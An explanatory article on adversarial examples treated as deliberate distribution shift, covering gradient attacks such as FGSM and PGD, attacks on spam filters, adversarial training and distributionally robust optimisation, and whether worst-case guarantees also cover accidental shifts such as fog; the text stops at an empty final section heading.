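# Adversarial examples as deliberate distribution shift, and whether robust optimisation protects against both accidental and malicious shift

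## What distribution shift, adversarial examples and robust optimisation are

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new inputs, such as "spam" to an email or "cat" to a photograph. It is reliable only on inputs that resemble those examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Shift can be accidental, as when fog, a new camera or a hospital with different patients changes the data without anyone intending the model to fail. It is malicious when someone chooses inputs to make the model fail. The most studied malicious inputs are adversarial examples, which an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong.

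Robust optimisation is a family of training methods that minimise the worst loss over a defined set of possible changes to the data, instead of the average loss on the data as given. In deep learning, researchers developed it mainly as a defence against attackers. But a bound on the worst-case loss holds for any change in the set, whether a spammer or a broken sensor produces it, so one method might protect against both malicious and accidental shift. Preparing for an attacker's worst case might also waste effort, or do harm, when the real change is accidental, such as fog.

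### The assumption that training and test data match

In this section, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label and $P$ is the probability distribution that produces pairs of them. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, picks the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss on the training pairs, where the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Good results on the training pairs carry over to new pairs if both come from the same $P$. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) points out that textbook techniques assume a shared $P$, and covers the cases where that assumption is false.

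The data a model is used on can differ from its training data in several ways. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but the relation between input and label, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. This happens when a model trained on studio photographs is used on photographs taken at dusk, where a picture of a dog should still be labelled "dog". In label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but each class looks the same as before. For example, flu has the same symptoms in July as in January, but far more of the people in a January waiting room have it. In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ itself changes. If a reader who once wanted a shop's newsletter now marks it as junk, the correct label for an identical email has changed.

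Covariate shift would not harm a model that had learned the true $p(y \mid x)$ everywhere. Real models approximate it well only where they had plenty of training data, and their behaviour elsewhere is mostly a by-product of the fitting procedure. Adversarial examples show that models can fail even very close to a training example.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

The study of such inputs began with spam filters in the mid-2000s and moved to image classifiers about a decade later. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named them "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network output a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They found such a change for every image they tried on every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see.

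Adversarial changes caused more errors than larger amounts of random noise. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable to a person, but the classifier still identified 51% of them correctly. The altered images also transferred between networks. Those built against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a separately trained network with layers of 100 units, while random noise 1.5 times as large caused no errors.

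Calling a model "secure" means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. For images, the usual threat model lets the attacker change every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. This is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ for a change $\delta$. Another common choice limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$, so the attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones.

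These limits are a proxy for the requirement that a person would still give the altered image the same label, which is harder to specify. The proxy fails if the budget is too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) noted in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an earlier defence had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. With pixels between 0 and 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can tell the images apart. The 70% therefore reflected the weakness of the attack used in the test.

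What the attacker knows matters about as much as the budget. Early work on spam assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this assumption unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to defeat it. Mądry and colleagues later measured the difference that knowledge makes, using a network they had trained to resist attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when the attacker could use the network's own parameters, to 64.2% when the attacker ran the same procedure on an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when the copy had received standard training.

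### Why many tiny changes add up

The simplest model that has adversarial examples is a linear classifier, and there the whole mechanism fits in a few lines. The classifier multiplies each input coordinate by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and chooses a label by the sign of the result:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b.$$

If an attacker adds $\delta$ to the input, the score changes by $w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i$. With a budget of $\varepsilon$ per coordinate, the attacker makes each term as large as possible by setting $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which contributes $\varepsilon |w_i|$. The total change is

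$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1,$$

the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. To lower the score, the attacker flips every sign. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, drew the consequence: with $n$ coordinates and an average absolute weight of $m$, the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$. The largest change to any one pixel stays at $\varepsilon$ however many pixels there are, while the effect on the score grows in proportion to their number.

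A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has $n = 784$ inputs. If each weight has size $m = 0.1$ and the attacker can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each pixel can move the score by only 0.001, but together they can move it by 0.784. If a separate coin flip instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.01, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum has mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.028. The attacker's change to the score is 28 times that standard deviation. This ratio equals $\sqrt{n}$, so it grows with resolution. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, it is about 388.

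Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs a probability) trained to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% on digits altered with a budget of 0.25, though a person can still read the altered digits easily.

They then made the bolder claim that deep networks have adversarial examples for the same reason, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* still described this as the generally accepted explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives evidence against a literal reading of it. The paper calculates exactly where a network's output is linear along a line between two inputs. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many separate linear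 pieces, and tended to cross more of them than a path in a random direction did. The linear argument is a theorem about linear models, but for deep networks it is at best a rough intuition about high dimensions, even though the attack it inspired works.

### Gradient attacks

For a network there is no single list of weights to read off, but calculus supplies a local substitute. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, gives for each pixel the direction in which a small change makes the loss grow. The same algorithm that trains networks computes it cheaply. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full size in that direction:

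$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, this single step made a well-trained network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

One large step can overshoot, since the gradient describes the loss only near the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient at each:

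1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel a small distance in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any pixel has moved further than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times.

When training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

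PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst change, because a network's loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached were far apart but almost equal in height. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The evidence for the conjecture is good, but it isn't a proof, and accuracy measured under any attack is only an upper limit on accuracy against the best attacker. For example, their hardened MNIST network scored 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts.

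### In what sense an attack is a distribution shift

Suppose that test inputs would have come from $P$, and that an attacker replaces each input $x$ with another, $A(x)$. The model now meets data from a new distribution, $P_A$. Under it, the probability of an input $x'$ is the total original probability of everything that the attacker turns into $x'$. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, wrote this down for spam, where the attacker alters only the malicious class, labelled $+$:

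$$P_A(x' \mid +) = \sum_{x\,:\,A(x) = x'} P(x \mid +).$$

So an attack is a distribution shift by definition. Researchers also use the term this way. The 2009 volume on dataset shift has a chapter titled "An Adversarial View of Covariate Shift and a Minimax Approach", and *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes both corrupted and adversarial test inputs as "distribution shift".

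The type of shift depends on the attack. A photograph of a cat with a faint pattern added is still a photograph of a cat, so an attack on pixels is covariate shift. An attack on a spam filter can be concept shift, because it can change $p(y \mid x)$. Suppose the filter records only which words occur in a message. A message full of linguistics vocabulary is probably legitimate until spammers start pasting in that vocabulary, after which the same list of words is more likely to be spam.

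The shared definition leaves out three differences between adversarial and accidental shift. In adversarial shift, the new distribution depends on the model, the attacker looks for the worst case, and the distribution changes again when the defence changes.

Fog does not depend on the classifier, but an adversarial attack does. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), random perturbations are statistically independent of the input and the model, while an attacker crafts an adversarial perturbation for both. Dalvi and colleagues argued that existing methods for data that drifts over time could not solve the spam problem because they did not let the drift be a function of the classifier. This dependence also complicates testing. The same foggy photographs can fairly test any number of models, but a fixed set of attack images is a full-strength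 test only for the model that the attacker built them against. For every other model, the set is closer to ordinary shift, which is why Mądry and colleagues' network did so much better against images built on a copy than against images built on the network itself.

Dalvi and colleagues' experiments show how much the search for the worst case matters. They tested a naive Bayes spam filter, which weighs the evidence of each word separately, on a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 when a simulated spammer could choose up to 20 words to add to each. Dalvi and colleagues also tried an accidental change, by training the filter on this collection and testing it on a different one. The results were only marginally worse than those of a filter trained on the second collection, so changing the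 whole source of the mail did less damage than the spammer's added words. This was a mild test, however, because they left the differing share of spam in the two collections out of the calculation, which removes any label shift.

Dalvi and colleagues then modelled filtering as a game and designed a filter that responds to the spammer's attack. For each message, the new filter estimates how likely it is that a spammer produced it by disguising a different message. When the spammer added words, it missed 93 spam messages, about as few as before the attack. When the spammer could instead replace words with synonyms, the new filter only partly recovered, reducing misses from 408 to 164. These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the filter knows which kinds of change the spammer can make. Real opponents can adapt in ways that don't fit these assumptions.

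When the spammer and the filter both kept adapting, neither settled on a fixed strategy. The spammer padded messages with the words that looked most innocent, the retrained filter began to treat those words as suspicious, and the spammer switched to others. Once the original words no longer appeared in spam, the filter went back to treating them as innocent, and the spammer used them again. The filter's performance alternated between two values for as long as the game ran. Accidental shift, such as a change in the weather, does not adapt to a defence, so a defence that works against it one day will, other things being equal, work the next.

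### Training against the worst case

Standard training aims at the lowest average loss on data from $P$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the most damaging change within the budget. The outer minimum is the defender's, to find parameters for which even that change does little damage. The set over which the maximum runs is the uncertainty set, here a small box around each input. (Distributionally robust optimisation takes the worst case over a set of whole distributions instead.)

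If a change moves each input by at most $\varepsilon$ and leaves its label the same, the average loss on the changed data cannot exceed the value of this objective, because the maximum already covers that change. This bound applies whether the change comes from sensor noise or an attack. The objective gives no bound for larger changes.

Worst-case training for both accidental and malicious shift predates deep learning. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained linear classifiers to withstand the deletion of any $K$ features from each input, and motivated the method with both dead camera pixels and words that spammers stop using. The worst deletion is easy to find because it removes the $K$ features that contribute most to the correct answer. They trained against the worst case because nobody knows in advance which features will fail, and a model of random failure might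 be wrong.

Globerson and Roweis simulated accidental damage in their digit test by deleting pixels at random from the test images. Their classifier lost less accuracy than a support vector machine, the standard linear method of the time. With 50 pixels missing at random, it was best at telling 4s from 7s when it had been trained against the worst possible deletion of about 25 pixels. Random damage is milder than chosen damage of the same size, so a defender who wants protection against accidents should probably train for a worst case smaller than the expected accident. The method also beat the support vector machine on spam, but the words were deleted by Globerson and Roweis, not by spammers responding to the classifier.

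For neural networks, the difficulty was the amount of computation needed to find the inner maximum. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training, but each one required a slow search. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM, which was fast enough to make new ones at every update. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and errors on ordinary digits also fell slightly. As a control, they trained with random noise of the same maximum size, and the error rate on FGSM examples stayed between 86% and 90%. This is roughly what one would expect, because the contributions of random noise tend to cancel.

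Mądry and colleagues found that, at large perturbation budgets, networks trained against the one-step attack FGSM could overfit to the narrow range of examples it produces and remain defenceless against PGD. They instead trained with PGD, running the attack on the current network for each batch of images and then updating the parameters as usual on the altered images. With seven attack steps, each update needs about eight gradient computations instead of one. The network also has to be large. Small networks trained this way predicted the same class for every image, although standard training made them accurate classifiers.

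On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD and 87.3% on unaltered images. Standard training of the same kind of network reached 95.2% on unaltered images. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network reached 89.3% under the strongest attack and 98.8% without one. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker could change pixels by slightly more than the 0.3 limit used in training, but it kept considerable resistance to changes limited by Euclidean length, which it had never trained against. Fog, blur and a new camera routinely change pixels by more than any such limit allows, so any protection adversarial training gives against them has to come from what the network learned during training, and only experiments can measure that protection.

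## Theory that puts both kinds of shift into one worst-case problem

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) takes the worst case over whole distributions instead of separately for each input, so protection against an attacker and protection against a new camera become the same kind of problem. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, start from this idea. They want a model to keep working when the data distribution changes, and their examples of such changes are covariate shift, a new domain and adversarial attacks. The objective is

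$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the uncertainty set, usually all distributions close to the training distribution $P$ in some sense. The idea is older than machine learning. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, trace it to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a newsvendor should order when the vendor knows only the mean and variance of demand.

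If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only $P$, this is standard training. If it contains every distribution, the objective is the loss on the single worst input, which no useful model can keep low. The objective therefore depends on how "close" is defined, as a small example shows. Suppose three inputs lie on a line at 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0, each with probability one third and the correct label "positive". A classifier labels an input positive only if it is above 0, so it makes no errors on these data but would err on a positive input at 0 or below.

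### Distance as the cost of moving probability

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand. A transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much sand goes from each place in the first pile to each place in the second, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(P, Q) = \Big(\inf_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(z, z')\sim\pi}\big[d(z, z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

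Here $d$ is the distance between two individual data points. With $p = 1$, $W_p$ is the average distance moved. With $p = 2$, it is the root mean square, which gives long moves more weight. As $p$ goes to infinity, only the longest move matters, even if very little sand moves that far.

In the example, take all distributions within a distance of 0.2, a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.2:

- With $p = \infty$, each point may move by up to 0.2. Only the point at 0.1 can reach 0, so the worst error rate is 1/3.
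- With $p = 1$, the average move may be 0.2, which gives the three points a total budget of 0.6. Moving the first point by 0.1 and the second by 0.5 uses all of it, and the worst error rate is 2/3.
- With $p = 2$, the squared moves may add up to 0.12. The first point uses 0.01. Moving all of the second would take 0.25, so only 44% of its probability can cross, and the worst error rate is 48%.

The same radius thus allows more damage when $p$ is smaller, and in some problems the damage is unlimited. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) excludes $1 \le p < 2$ because the worst-case squared error is then infinite. Moving a fraction $q$ of the data by a distance $D$ uses $qD^p$ of the budget but adds error in proportion to $qD^2$. If $p$ is below 2, an opponent can therefore add as much error as desired on a fixed budget by moving a smaller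 fraction of the data further.

For classification, researchers usually treat examples with different labels as infinitely far apart, so that only inputs can move. Every distribution in the ball then has the same proportion of each label as $P$. The ball therefore excludes label shift, such as the January rise in flu cases, however large its radius.

According to Kuhn and colleagues, when $p = 1$ the worst-case loss is at most the average loss on the original data plus the radius times the steepest slope of the loss, and for logistic regression this bound is exact. If $d$ is the largest change to any one coordinate, that slope is $\|w\|_1$, the sum of absolute weights, which also determines how much an attacker can move a linear classifier's score. Keeping the weights small therefore limits the damage from a shift of a given size, whether accidental or malicious.

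### Adversarial training as a special case

Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, showed that the adversarial training objective is exactly DRO over a ball with $p = \infty$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{d(x,x') \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y)\Big] \;=\; \sup_{Q\,:\,W_\infty(P,Q) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

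Moving every input to the worst point within $\varepsilon$ of it produces a new distribution. No input moves further than $\varepsilon$, so this distribution lies in the ball, and the right-hand side is at least as large as the left. Conversely, as Pydi and Jog (2022) explain in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, a distribution $Q$ is in the ball exactly when some plan turns $P$ into $Q$ without moving any probability further than $\varepsilon$. Under that plan, the loss at each point's destination is at most the worst loss within $\varepsilon$ of its starting point. Averaging over all points shows that the right-hand side cannot exceed the left.

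The equality needs some technical conditions. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves it for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, which guarantees that a worst point exists. Pydi and Jog found that the left-hand side may not be well defined for arbitrary classifiers, and gave conditions under which the common definitions of adversarial risk agree. These results make the theory more rigorous but make little difference to a practitioner.

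The right-hand side does not depend on an attacker, so the bound also covers shifts that arise in other ways. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) applies it to an attack on the training data rather than the test data. If someone has moved each training image by at most $\varepsilon$, the clean test images are a shift of at most $\varepsilon$ from the training images. Adversarial training on the tampered images therefore minimises an upper bound on the ordinary loss on clean ones.

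For finite $p$, Staib and Jegelka proved that the DRO worst case is at least as bad as the adversarial training one, because the opponent can perturb some inputs by less than $\varepsilon$ and others by more. A model with low worst-case loss under DRO therefore has a loss at least as low against an attacker limited to $\varepsilon$ per input. But DRO was not the better training method in their MNIST experiments. Of the networks they attacked with a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method, the one that made the fewest errors had been trained against that same attack with ordinary adversarial training. Staib and Jegelka suggest that their DRO algorithms may not have reached the optimum, or that the DRO model has a higher loss against the weaker attacker because it was trained to withstand the stronger one.

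### Replacing the budget with a price

A shared budget makes the inner maximum harder to compute, since how far one input may move depends on how far all the others have moved. Sinha and colleagues removed this dependence by charging for movement. Let $c(x', x)$ be the cost of moving $x$ to $x'$, let $W_c$ be the average cost of the cheapest plan, and let $\gamma \ge 0$ be a price per unit of cost. Each input then has its own problem, to maximise loss minus the charge:

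$$\phi_\gamma(\theta, x, y) = \sup_{x'} \big\{L(\theta, x', y) - \gamma\, c(x', x)\big\}.$$

Training minimises the average of $\phi_\gamma$. To see how this bounds the original worst case, take any $Q$ with $W_c(Q, P) \le \rho$. Since $\rho - W_c(Q,P)$ is not negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_Q[L] + \gamma\big(\rho - W_c(Q, P)\big) \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma].$$

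The second step holds because, under the cheapest plan, $\mathbb{E}_Q[L] - \gamma W_c(Q,P)$ is an average of loss minus charge, and $\phi_\gamma$ is the largest value that this difference can take for each input. The bound holds at every price, and for continuous losses and costs the best price makes it exact:

$$\sup_{Q\,:\,W_c(Q,P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[L] = \inf_{\gamma \ge 0}\big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma]\big\}.$$

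We can check this on the three points, with a loss of 1 for each error, a cost equal to the distance moved, and $\gamma = 2$. Moving the first point to 0 raises its loss by 1 and incurs a penalty, $\gamma$ times the cost, of 0.2, for a net gain of 0.8. For the second point the penalty equals the gain, and for the third it exceeds the gain. The average of $\phi_\gamma$ is therefore 0.8/3, and adding $\gamma\rho = 0.4$ gives 2/3, the same worst case as before.

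Penalising the distance an input moves also makes the worst input easier to find, provided the loss is smooth. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, so the loss never curves upwards more sharply than $K$. If the penalty is $\gamma$ times half the squared distance, subtracting it from the loss adds downward curvature of $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is greater than $K$, the result is concave with a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. Projected gradient descent, which does not use the penalty, has no such guarantee.

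With these pieces, Sinha and colleagues proved a certificate. With high probability over the $n$ training examples, for every radius $\rho$,

$$\sup_{Q\,:\,W_c(Q,P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[L] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta, x_i, y_i) + e_n,$$

where $e_n$ is a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and grows with the complexity of the model class. The inequality covers the true population, including data that the model has not seen, and a developer can compute the first two terms. It bounds the average loss under any shift whose average cost is at most $\rho$. It gives no assurance about any particular input.

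The condition that $\gamma$ exceed $K$ restricts the method to small shifts, because a large $\gamma$ corresponds to a small radius. It also excludes networks built from rectified linear units, the most common component, which output zero for negative inputs, because they have a kink at zero. For those networks, Sinha and colleagues proved that finding the worst input is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They used a smooth substitute for these units. On MNIST, their network labelled at least 99% of ordinary test digits correctly, and loss minus charge had the single-peak shape for 98% of the training digits. The method matched or beat other forms of adversarial training against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones. Their plots of the certificate leave out $e_n$, and they acknowledge that the full bound may be too large to be useful where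 security is critical.

### Sets that only reweight the data

Another family of uncertainty sets measures closeness by how much the probability of each example changes. Let $r(x, y)$ be the ratio of the new probability of an example to its old one. An $f$-divergence set contains the distributions for which

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[f(r(x,y))\big] \le \delta,$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. The choice $f(r) = r\log r$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(r) = (r-1)^2$ gives the Pearson divergence. Nothing in the formula depends on where examples lie, so two images that differ in one pixel are as unrelated as a cat and a lorry.

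In the versions that machine learning mostly uses, an example with zero probability under $P$ keeps zero probability, so the opponent can make observed examples more or less common but cannot create new ones. (Some divergences, such as total variation, do allow new examples unless the set is defined to exclude them.) In the three-point example, the classifier is right about all three points, so its worst error rate is 0 whatever the radius. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, give this restriction as the reason why such sets cannot describe adversarial examples. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out a related problem with finite samples: a KL set centred on a sample typically has no chance of containing the true distribution,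 while a Wasserstein ball of suitable size can.

Reweighting describes some accidental shifts, including the label shift that the usual Wasserstein ball leaves out. But Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that it often achieves nothing for classification.

Their first theorem concerns the error rate. Every example is either right or wrong, so the opponent's best move is to shift weight from the right ones to the wrong ones, and the damage depends only on how many are wrong to begin with. For the Pearson divergence and a classifier with ordinary error rate $R$, the worst-case error rate works out as

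$$R + \sqrt{\delta R(1-R)}$$

until it reaches 1. With $\delta = 0.5$, a classifier that errs on 10% of examples has a worst case of 31%, and one that errs on 20% has a worst case of 48%. A lower ordinary error rate always means a lower worst case, so choosing the classifier with the best worst case is the same as choosing the one with the best ordinary accuracy. This holds for any $f$-divergence of this kind, as long as the worst case is below 100%.

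In practice, training minimises a smooth stand-in for the error rate, such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues showed that if the model can represent any function and the true distribution is available, DRO with common stand-ins still gives the optimal classifier for the training distribution. With limited data and a limited model, DRO and standard training can give different classifiers, but for binary classification any solution found by DRO is also a solution of standard training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss penalises large mistakes more heavily, which makes training more sensitive to mislabelled and unusual examples. The result weakens the case for DRO less in regression, where the training loss is usually the one that matters in use, so a model with a low worst-case loss is more robust.

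Hu and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets, using linear models and the KL divergence. On all eight, DRO over all reweightings had a higher ordinary error rate than standard training. Their theorem implies that its worst-case error rate was also higher, even though DRO was meant to reduce that rate.

This happens because the opponent can choose a separate weight for every example. Hu and colleagues instead allowed the opponent to change only how common whole groups, such as classes, are. On a letter-recognition dataset, this reduced the worst-case error under a change in class proportions from 36.6% to 22.5%, while the ordinary error rate rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. The method requires someone to name the groups in advance, and later work on group DRO also starts from named groups.

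### Guarantees from a finite sample

An uncertainty ball in DRO can allow for sampling error or for a real change in the data. A training sample never matches its population exactly, and a ball meant to cover this error should shrink towards zero radius as the sample grows. A ball meant to protect against a real change needs a fixed radius, because a change such as fog does not get smaller when a developer collects more photographs. Much of the theory of DRO concerns shrinking balls and therefore addresses overfitting, which matters less here than real changes in the data. Kuhn and colleagues, whose survey covers both kinds of set, consider the statistical properties of DRO still underexplored.

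Birrell and Shen worked with a fixed radius. They proved that the best worst-case loss on a sample is close to the best worst-case loss on the population. The chance that it is off in a given direction by $2D_n + t$ or more is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2 n}{\beta^2}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the largest possible loss and $D_n$ measures the complexity of the model class. For $\beta = 1$, $t = 0.01$ and 50,000 training examples, this probability is about 1 in 22,000. Whether the bound is informative for a large network therefore depends on $D_n$, which approaches zero only under suitable assumptions. The theorem extends earlier guarantees to attacks with a soft limit, where an input may leave the $\varepsilon$ box if the damage is large enough. A companion theorem covers sets in which the opponent both reweights examples and moves them. Such a combined set is the natural candidate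 for covering accidental and malicious shift together, since it can contain a change in the mix of patients as well as an altered scan, although Birrell and Shen's purpose is protection against attacks.

*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also combines the two kinds of set, to reduce robust overfitting. This is a common failure of adversarial training in which accuracy against attacks peaks and then falls on test images while it keeps improving on training images. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in Wasserstein DRO, and attributed it to the difference between the sample and the population. Their set allows movement of up to $\varepsilon$ in Wasserstein distance and then, to cover sampling error, a change of up to $\kappa$ in KL divergence. They report that training with this set substantially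 reduced the overfitting.

Their theorem states that the loss on the true distribution is below the worst-case training loss with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-\kappa n}\left(\frac{4}{s}\right)^{m},$$

where $s$ is a small length that depends on $\varepsilon$, and $m$ is the number of balls of radius $s$ needed to cover the space of possible inputs. The theorem has no condition on the size of the network, which is unusual and attractive. But the probability is above zero only if $\kappa$ exceeds $m \log(4/s)/n$, and $m$ grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Liu and colleagues answer that images occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, about 26 for CIFAR-10.

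That is still too many, because even if two balls per dimension were enough, $m$ would be $2^{26}$, or about 67 million, and with 50,000 training images $\kappa$ would have to be over 1,300. A $\kappa$ of 7 already lets the opponent put 99.9% of the probability on the single worst image. The theorem is correct but gives no useful guarantee for realistic images, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

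Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, gave up the certificate in exchange for a method that works on existing large networks. They note that a fixed price, as in Sinha and colleagues' method, corresponds to some radius but not necessarily the one the developer wants. They instead set the radius directly and approximate the worst case for small radii. For $p = 2$ and a limit on the largest pixel change, the approximation moves each image by

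$$\rho \, \frac{g_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_j g_j^2}},$$

where $g_i$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient for image $i$. Images on which the loss is more sensitive move further. With two images whose gradients are 1 and 3 and a radius of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the first moves by 3.6 and the second by 10.7, while ordinary adversarial training would allow each of them 8.

This approximation requires only that the loss have a bounded slope, so it avoids the condition on $K$. Bai and colleagues took five CIFAR-10 networks that already resisted attacks and used the approximation to train them for up to 20 more rounds. The networks became more robust to attackers who divide a budget among images and kept their robustness to attackers with a fixed limit per image. The gains were smaller for networks originally trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images.

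### Whether a real shift lies inside the set

Suppose fog moves all three points in the example down by 0.6. They land at −0.5, −0.1 and 1.4, and the error rate is 2/3, which equals the worst case for an average move of 0.2 only by coincidence. The fog is at distance 0.6 from the original data for every $p$, so it lies outside both the ball that limits each point's move and the ball that limits the average move, and neither guarantee covers it. Thicker fog that moved every point by 2 would cause an error rate of 100%.

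A guarantee against attacks can say something about shifts outside its own ball. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) considers a new distribution whose average distance from the old one is at most $\mu$, and proves that

$$\text{error under the shift} \;\le\; \text{error when each point may move by } R \;+\; \frac{\mu}{R}.$$

The bound holds for any $R$ because, if points move by $\mu$ on average, at most a fraction $\mu/R$ of them can move further than $R$, and the first term covers the rest. It is the most direct theoretical link between resisting an attacker and coping with accidental shift. In the example, a light haze that moves points by 0.05 on average gives a bound of about 43%, with $R$ just under 0.5. For the fog, the best choice of $R$ gives 97%, which is almost uninformative. The bound is below 100% only if $R$ is larger than $\mu$, so this argument can't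 use robustness to imperceptible changes to guarantee anything about accidents that change images visibly.

A larger ball would include the fog, but it has a drawback that doesn't appear in the three-point example, where every input has the same label. Pydi and Jog note that a classifier can have zero adversarial risk only if the two classes are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. If we add a fourth input at −0.3 with the label "negative" and set $\varepsilon = 0.6$ to include the fog, the ball also includes distributions in which the positive inputs move down while the negative one moves up. No threshold classifies every input correctly under all of these distributions. The threshold with the lowest worst-case error is just below −0.5, and it gets the negative input wrong even in clear weather. Real fog would move all four inputs the same way and keep their order, so a classifier that could detect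 the fog would only have to lower its threshold.

DRO theory therefore guarantees that a model's loss stays below a computable level for every shift in the set, accidental or malicious, but not that next winter's fog or next year's patients will be in the set. Checking this requires data from the new conditions, and anyone with labelled data from them can measure the model's accuracy directly. The fog example also suggests that the set's shape matters as much as its size, and that a set built from the ways weather changes photographs might protect against fog with a much smaller trade-off than a ball that includes every direction.

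## Theory and tests of whether accidental and malicious errors share a cause

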